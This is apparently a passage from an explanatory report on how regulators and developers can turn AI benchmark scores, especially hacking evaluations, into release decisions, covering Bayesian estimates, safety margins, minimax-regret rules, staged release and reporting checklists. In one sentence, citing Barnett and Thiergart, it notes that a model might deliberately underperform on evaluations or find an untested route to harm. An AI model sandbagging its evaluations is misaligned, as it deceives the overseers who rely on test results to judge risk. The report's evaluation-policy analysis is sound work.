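Jackson and colleagues would take the probabilities from tests, past incidents and expert opinion, counting each expert's estimate as a certain number of real cases. For example, an estimated success rate of 30% might count as 20 cases, 6 of them successes. If 15 of the next 30 real cases succeed, the estimate becomes 21 out of 50, or 42%.

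One worked example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. In a cited experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an automated system had researched and sent, compared with 12% for conventional phishing. A click rate can be entered into a network almost directly, but a benchmark score must first be linked to something that happens to victims.

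Their proposal also has serious limits. Data on AI-assisted attacks is scarce, experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and security companies may exaggerate dangers that help them sell products. Nobody has a record of intolerable outcomes to check a network's predictions against. Even a correct probability wouldn't settle how much risk a regulator should accept, which Jackson and colleagues consider a question for society. The proposal's main advantage is that critics can see which number they disagree with.

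### Ruling a capability out

In the invented network, a low score cut the probability of the capability from 20% to 3%, while a high score raised it only to 43%. We should expect this difference when a test measures a prerequisite for the feared capability. For example, any model that can take over a defended computer network can also take over the same network without its defences. A model that fails the easier test therefore can't do the harder task, but one that passes may still be stopped by the defences.

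The argument holds only if the model had a fair chance to pass. AISI limits its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates their abilities. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved only five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but it solved the sixth every time without the limit. An attacker who can pay for more tokens has no reason to stay within the limit.

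A few failures can also be bad luck. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 consecutive failures. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length run of its simulated attack with Opus 4.6, so 300 runs would cost about $25,000, which a large developer can afford.

The test must also require only skills that the harmful act requires. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on the equipment that runs an industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

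A rule-out test stops working once models pass it. Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's research tasks that Anthropic lost its simplest evidence that the model could not replace the company's researchers, though the results did not show that it could.

AISI's short tasks have nearly reached the same point. Without the token limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The usual remedy is a harder test, but it may not stay hard for long. One such test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

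### How large is a safety margin?

A developer may want to act before a model reaches the cut score, but how much warning a 10-point margin gives depends on where the cut score lies. Take the invented benchmark with 60 tasks at level 5 and four at each level above it. A model at level 4 scores 20% and a model at level 5 scores 80%, so if the cut score is 80%, a 10-point margin gives no warning. If the cut score is 96%, the same margin covers two and a half levels.

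Zero Energy shows that success on a real test can jump sharply from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but its successor succeeded in every completed run. A policy that required action once models succeeded in, say, 20% of runs would have given no warning before the jump.

One alternative is to set the margin in months, making it long enough to cover the time until the next test and the time needed to prepare safeguards. Suppose the threshold is an 80% time horizon of eight hours on hacking tasks, and the developer tests its models every six months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. At that rate it would grow 1.7-fold between tests, so the developer should act at 4.8 hours. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Models would then go from 4.8 hours to eight in three and a half months,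 before the next test, so the developer should have acted at 3.3 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the faster trend. A margin in months is easy to interpret, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the forecast used to set it.

A margin in **task difficulty** doesn't require a forecast. A developer whose threshold is expert-level hacking could act when a model becomes reliable on practitioner tasks, or when it takes over an undefended network. The size of the step between levels is unknown here too, but people can look at the tasks and judge what the step involves, though not how long it will take. AISI reported the first takeover of its weakly defended network in April 2026 and the first takeover of Zero Energy in December, so the easier test gave at most eight months' warning.

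The third possibility is a margin in **measured uplift**. If a policy's threshold is a threefold increase in novices' success, it might require action when the upper end of the uncertainty interval reaches 2. The trial by Hong and colleagues would have triggered action because its interval extends to 2.62, although the best estimate is only 1.4. This rule gives developers a reason to run larger trials, since a narrower interval is less likely to reach 2 by chance. But the trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, so the margin also has to allow for about six months of AI progress.

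### Levels described in words

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has indicators that rate AI by levels instead of points. They cover nine scales, including language, creativity and problem-solving, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD, the levels increase in difficulty and differ in kind, and AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

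A scale whose levels describe what a system can do is ordinal, so a policy could require safeguards at level 4 without assuming that the levels are evenly spaced. Readers can also learn from a level's wording what a system can do, which they can't learn from a score of 70% on a benchmark. OECD's *From PISA to AI* rates large language models at level 3 for language but only level 1 for problem-solving, where older systems that follow explicit rules reach level 2. These ratings cover systems released up to the end of 2024, before most reasoning models, so they are no guide to current systems.

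Linking the evidence to the levels still depends on expert judgement, because many of the abilities have no formal tests, especially at the higher levels. Thirty specialists developed the scales and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Five levels are also too few to show most of the progress between one model and the next. A model could improve a great deal within level 3 and then reach level 4 with one small further gain, so a developer would still need finer tests to anticipate that change.

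The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could mark human-level general intelligence. This rule does not average the scales, so a system could not make up for poor problem-solving with fluent language.

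## What should a decision-maker do with a score gap of unknown size?

A regulator may have to decide about a model before anyone has run a trial or built a realistic simulation. Suppose it controls the release of AI models that could help hackers, and has studied two closely. It judged the risk acceptable for the one that scored 55% on a hacking benchmark and too high for the one that scored 75%. A company now wants to release a model that scores 65%.

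If risk rises with score, every model that scores 55% or less is acceptable and every model that scores 75% or more is not. The limit of acceptable risk is somewhere in between. The new model, at 65%, is too dangerous if the limit is 60% but acceptable if it is 70%. The regulator doesn't know where the limit is, so it can't judge the model from the fact that 65 is halfway between 55 and 75.

Running the benchmark again wouldn't settle the question either. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) separates statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however much data of the same kind one collects. The regulator has an identification problem, so it needs a stronger assumption or a different kind of evidence. The 65% model is a case of ambiguity, where even a large amount of data might not reveal the best choice.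 *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) credits Manski with the related distinction between ambiguity and uncertainty, where enough data would reveal the best choice.

### The stakes and the curve

Let a safe release be worth 1, let a harmful release cost 9, and let withholding the model be worth 0. If p is the chance that the model exceeds the limit, releasing it is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

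Release is therefore worthwhile only if p is below 10%. If a harmful release counted as a loss of 4, the cutoff would be 20%, and with a loss of 99 it would be 1%. No benchmark can determine these numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

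The chance p depends on the score-to-capability mapping, g. Suppose the regulator thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range of capability between the two earlier models. Then p is the share of that range that the new model has covered:

p = (g(65) − g(55)) / (g(75) − g(55)).

If g is a straight line, p is 50% and releasing the model is worth −4. But the benchmark may contain many similar tasks that models start to solve as their scores rise from 55% to 65%. Those ten points might then cover only a twentieth of the range. In that case p is 5% and releasing the model is worth +0.5, so the same score would favor release.

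### Four ways to choose

The simplest approach is to assume a straight line, and it has respectable precedents. Ho and colleagues started by assuming that accuracy rises roughly in line with capability unless a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and used the logistic curve to smooth the transitions. A regulator who assumes a straight line puts p at 50% and withholds the model.

This conclusion holds under several other assumptions about how capability relates to score. If capability follows the square of the score, p is 46%; if it follows the log-odds, 47%; and if it follows the square root, 52%. For p to fall below 10%, the ten points above 65% would have to cover more than nine times as much capability as the ten points below it. This can happen, as in the invented benchmark where one step in ability added 60 points and the next added 4, but only if the curve relating score to capability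 is strongly bent.

Assuming a straight line is much less safe for a model that scores 57%. The line puts p at exactly 10%, so even a slight curve determines the decision. The log-odds scale gives 9%, which favours release, while the square-root scale gives 11%, which favours withholding. A regulator can try several curves to see how much the choice matters in a particular case.

A second approach is to **average over plausible curves**. The regulator gives each curve a probability and chooses the action with the highest average value. If it gives equal weight to the curves that put p at 5% and 50%, the average p is 27.5% and releasing the model is worth −1.75. The regulator would release the model only if it were more than 89% confident in the favourable curve. Averaging uses everything the regulator believes, but the weights are judgements on which competent experts could disagree.

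The **minimax-regret** rule doesn't need those weights. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. The regulator works out the largest possible regret for each option, then picks the option with the smallest. In the table, k is the cost of a perfectly accurate test of whether the model exceeds the limit.

| Choice | Regret if the model is acceptable | Regret if it exceeds the limit | Largest regret |
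|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Withhold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test, then decide | k | k | k |

Under this rule, withholding the model is better than releasing it, and testing is better than either whenever it costs less than 1. A regulator needs to know only the stakes to apply the rule, not the curve or any probabilities. The weakness is that the rule leaves out probabilities even when there is evidence about them. If there were good evidence that p was one in a thousand, a regulator following the rule would still refuse to release the model untested.

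Manski also describes a more pessimistic rule, maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome is 0 for withholding, −k for testing and −9 for releasing. A maximin regulator would therefore never test, however small k is, because the rule gives no weight to the benefit lost by withholding a safe model.

**Paying for a better test** is sensible under the other rules too, up to a price that depends on the rule.

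| Rule | What the regulator has to supply besides the stakes | Choice without a test | Highest price worth paying for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The assumed curve, and where the limit may lie | Withhold | 0.50 |
| Equal weights on p = 5% and p = 50% | Probabilities for the curves | Withhold | 0.725 |
| Maximin | Nothing | Withhold | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Nothing | Withhold | 1 |

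A decision to test further has to account for delay as well as the testers' fees. If a model would be useful for ten months before a successor replaces it, and its benefit builds up evenly, delaying deployment for three months of testing loses 30% of that benefit. Waiting five months for a new test like Zero Energy would lose half.

Real tests also make mistakes. If a test misses a share e of the models that exceed the limit, the largest regret is at least k + 9e. With a total cost k of 0.3, testing beats withholding only if e is below about 8%. A test that missed one in ten of these models would have a largest regret of at least 1.2, so under this rule the regulator would do better to withhold the model without testing it.

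On the other hand, the regulator can apply the result of a good test to later models. If the 65% model turns out to be acceptable, the unknown range shrinks to scores between 65% and 75%, and if not, to scores between 55% and 65%. The regulator could therefore reasonably spend more on the first test than one release is worth.

### Releasing to some people first

So far the regulator could only release the model to everyone or to nobody. Manski shows that if a decision can be divided, minimax regret always favours a mixture under ambiguity. With a benefit of 1 if the model is acceptable and a harm of 9 if it isn't, the best mixture is a release to one-tenth of users. The regulator then forgoes 0.9 of the benefit if the model is acceptable, and the harm is 0.9 if it isn't, so the largest regret is 0.9. A perfect test is now the better choice only if it costs less than that.

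This arithmetic holds only if harm shrinks in proportion to the number of users, which is doubtful for hacking. One skilled attacker among the first tenth of users could do most of the damage. A company that publishes a model's weights can't limit access to them to a tenth of the world.

Choosing the users carefully is more promising. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release as a game between an attacker and a defender. A public release gives both the newest model, while a pre-release gives it only to the defender and leaves the attacker one generation behind. Suppose a pre-release to defenders secured 40% of the benefit and caused a loss of 0.5 if the model exceeded the limit, perhaps because of leaks. The regret would be 0.6 if the model were within the limit and 0.5 if it exceeded it. Pre-release would then beat full release, withholding, and any test that costs more than 0.6.

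### When 65% may not lie between 55% and 75%

These calculations assume that the 65% model is more dangerous than the 55% model and less dangerous than the 75% model. That order can be wrong even if the benchmark's answer key is correct and no model has memorised the questions.

One cause is a mismatch between the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks and the difficulty of real ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a limit on the error this mismatch can cause. Suppose difficulty is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Let W be the average distance someone would have to shift the benchmark's tasks along that scale to match the real mix, and let L be the most that the performance gap between two models can change per unit of difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on real tasks by at most L × W, so if the benchmark gap is larger than L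 × W, the model that leads on the benchmark also leads on real tasks.

If W is 0.2 and L is 0.8, a mismatch could move a gap by up to 16 points. That couldn't reverse the order of the 55% and 75% models, which are 20 points apart, but the new model is only 10 points from each and could change places with either. The size of a gap is therefore useful evidence of which model is more capable, even when it is weak evidence of how much more capable. However, evaluators seldom know L or W. The proof also treats difficulty as a single quantity, so it doesn't cover models that are good at different things.

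A change of harness is another possible cause. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), rankings stay the same after such a change as long as scores under the old and new harnesses rise together and the remaining errors are too small to swap two models. Predicting the new scores is harder, because the evaluator also has to get their scale and starting point right. Rankings stayed roughly the same on all eight benchmarks in the study, but models with similar scores can still swap places, as GPT-6 Astra's reasoning settings did when ARC Prize changed the harness.

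*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two further ways a dangerous model could get a low score. An attacker, or a model acting by itself, might find a way to cause the harm that doesn't require the tested skills. Evaluators might also fail to elicit the model's full abilities, because they lack the right tools or the model deliberately underperforms. A company that knows models are acceptable up to 55% also has little reason to look for better prompts for a model that scores 54%.

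If a higher score doesn't reliably indicate more of what the benchmark is meant to measure, the regulator can't use the scores to answer its question about the new model. It also can't approve a later model that scores 50% just because an earlier one that scored 55% was acceptable.

### Should the gap count at all?

People who would still use score gaps point out that scores are predictive. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two underlying dimensions were enough to usefully predict a model's missing benchmark results from its existing ones. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) want evaluators to be much more explicit about what scores mean, but they discuss two related views held by others. One is that developers need simple scores to make quick decisions, and can tolerate some vagueness if the scores track later performance. The other is that a benchmark should predict failures, safety incidents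 and user satisfaction, whether or not anyone can interpret the skill behind it. A regulator who waited for a proven interval scale might wait for decades, while companies release new models every few months.

So far, benchmark scores have mostly predicted other scores, but a regulator needs to know about harm. In the laboratory trial, models with excellent biology results gave novices little measurable help. If a regulator had records of 40 models, with both their scores and the harm or uplift that followed, it could fit a curve to the outcomes instead of assuming one. It could then defend using score gaps within the range of those models, but in the hacking example it has records of only two.

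*The Oracle's Gambit* offers a different reason to care about gaps. In its model, the effect of a public release depends on how far the release is ahead of the previous one, rather than on its absolute capability. But the capability figures come from what it calls an LLM-Delphi panel (Delphi is a method of pooling expert estimates), and the panel's members disagreed enough that the study tested how much this affected its conclusions. The result supports measuring the capability gap, but not using benchmark scores to do so.

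A stricter regulator might use only the order of scores and cut scores, because conclusions based on these hold whatever the shape of the scale. This also has legal advantages, since a company can check in advance whether its model scores more than 55%, and neither side can win an argument by choosing a curve that favors it.

The drawback is that the regulator treats a model at 56% like one at 74%. If the limit is really at 73%, the regulator could withhold several acceptable models before anyone tests one. Suppose it refuses twenty models that each have a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. On average, 19 would have been safe and one harmful, so refusing them all gives up a net benefit of 10. The opposite mistake is worse with these stakes. If the regulator releases twenty models because it believes the chance is 5%, but the chance is really 50%, it can expect ten safe releases and ten harmful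 ones, a net loss of 80. This larger loss supports caution about the 65% model, but it doesn't justify leaving the range between 55% and 75% untested.

Using a gap **only to trigger closer study** limits the harm from a mistake. Suppose the regulator orders a full assessment of any model that scores at least 5 points above the best model it has cleared. If the extra points turn out to mean little, the company has paid for an assessment but can still release its model. Benchmarks suit this role because they are cheap. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks says they may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

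A gap can be too small to reach the trigger even when it represents a whole level of ability, which can be worth only 4 points on the invented benchmark. A regulator can avoid this by studying every model that scores above the best cleared one, however small the lead. It could then use gaps to decide which models to assess first. For example, one model might lead by 10 points on a hacking benchmark and another by 15 points on a biology benchmark, when the regulator has staff to assess only one of them this month. Choosing the wrong one would only cause delay, provided that neither company may release its model before it is assessed. The regulator also needs a deadline, because a model whose assessment never finishes is in effect banned.

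Some critics would give benchmarks no weight in such decisions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) provides part of the argument for this view. It examines how safety benchmarks stand in for real harms, and points to scores that depend on a chain of proxies whose validity the designers assumed without justification. A percentage looks exact, so officials may trust it more than an admission that nobody knows. Barnett and Thiergart warn of this false sense of security. They would let regulators halt development if tests show unacceptable danger or if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests.

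Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations provide useful information even when the assumptions behind them lack justification, but that developers shouldn't then use the results to argue that a model is safe. Scores can still count as some evidence of danger. A model that takes over a realistic network has shown a dangerous ability, whatever the shape of the scale, while one that fails might have succeeded with better tools.

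A regulator that ignored benchmarks entirely would still have to decide, and would rely more on the developer's judgement. Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview shows how hard that judgement is for outsiders to check. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), justified action doesn't always require a single established explanation of the evidence. How much evidence is enough depends on how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether anyone could reverse it, and what alternatives exist. By this standard, the regulator has good enough reason to withhold the 65% model for now, but not to call it dangerous, or to withhold it indefinitely when the benefit it is giving up outweighs the burden of a test.

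### What a report to the regulator should contain

The company can make the decision easier by separating what it measured from what it inferred. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example of a mismatch is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite as proof of general reasoning ability.

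Each of these three claims about the 65% model needs more evidence than the one before. "It solves 65% of these tasks" needs only the test results. "It is better at hacking than the 55% model" also needs evidence that the tasks represent hacking. "It is halfway to the model you rejected" needs all of that plus a curve relating scores to hacking ability, and the company should say which curve it has assumed.

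Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluator assumes some theory of capability, usually without saying so. A plain average treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory gives more credit for success on harder questions, and other methods infer whether the test-taker has mastered particular skills. Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. Plain averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the gaps between their scores differed. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions.

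The two skill-based theories also produced different results. The models scored markedly higher on social reasoning under one than under the other, because under that theory their wrong answers about films could be attributed to a lack of world knowledge. Jo and Wilson do not claim that any of the theories is correct.

They propose a four-part Evaluation Card on which evaluators state what a higher score should mean, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, and which conditions they varied or held fixed, such as the wording of prompts. Evaluators also check, where feasible, whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories, and try to explain any differences. For the hacking benchmark, the fourth part would include the values of p under several curves.

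NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's guide to statistical models for evaluation (NIST AI 800-3), likewise calls on evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. This matters even for simple comparisons, because some pairs of AI models differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not across the wider pool of similar questions. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* adds that the guide recommends reporting more than one statistical model in some cases. The statistical models NIST favours also contain a link function, which makes the assumed curve visible but doesn't prove that it is correct.

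They can also show whether a model is consistent. In NIST's data, some models averaged about 83% on both a small-table task and a formal logic task, but answered each table question more consistently. Consistency matters to a regulator because repeated attempts don't help a model that always solves the same 65% of hacking tasks, but they do help a less consistent one.

The most informative part of the report may be a list of newly solved tasks. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks, and the new model solves 130 (65%) while the old one solves 110 (55%). The gap of 20 could be 34 tasks that only the new model solves minus 14 that only the old one solves. If most of the 34 involve moving from one machine to another inside a network, the new model may now be able to carry out a stage of an attack that attackers were missing. If the 34 are spread across every category, it may just make fewer careless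 mistakes.

The company should also compare the list with whatever led the regulator to reject the 75% model. If the regulator was worried about 12 particular tasks and the new model solves 11 of them, its lower overall score is little reassurance. If it solves none, the case for release is much stronger than "halfway" suggests. The report should describe these tasks in enough detail for experts to judge them, rather than rely on labels such as "easy" or "hard". NIST found that the difficulty labels GPQA's question-setters wrote were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

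A report on the 65% model might therefore include entries like these.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is more capable at hacking than the 55% model, by an unknown amount |
| Assumed curve | A straight line from 55% to 75%, which puts the chance of exceeding the limit at 50% |
| Results under other curves | 46% to 52% for three mild curves, and 5% if the points above 65% are worth 19 times as much as those below |
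| Newly solved tasks | 34 gained and 14 lost, with a description of each |
| Comparison with the rejected model | How many of the 12 tasks behind the rejection the new model solves |
| Conditions | Software, number of attempts, spending limit and safeguards during the tests |
| What would change the conclusion | A full takeover of a realistic network, or repeated failure at its easier stages after a serious effort to help the model succeed |

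The last entry has a counterpart in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for developers' reports. Under the checklist, developers state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote those conditions down before testing. They also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether staff disagreed about them. Most of these items would apply equally well to hacking, but the checklist has no separate item for the assumed curve, so a regulator would have to add one.

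Publishing a list of newly solved hacking tasks could help attackers. When details are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the full version to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the public report. Someone other than the developer would then have seen which tasks account for the ten points.
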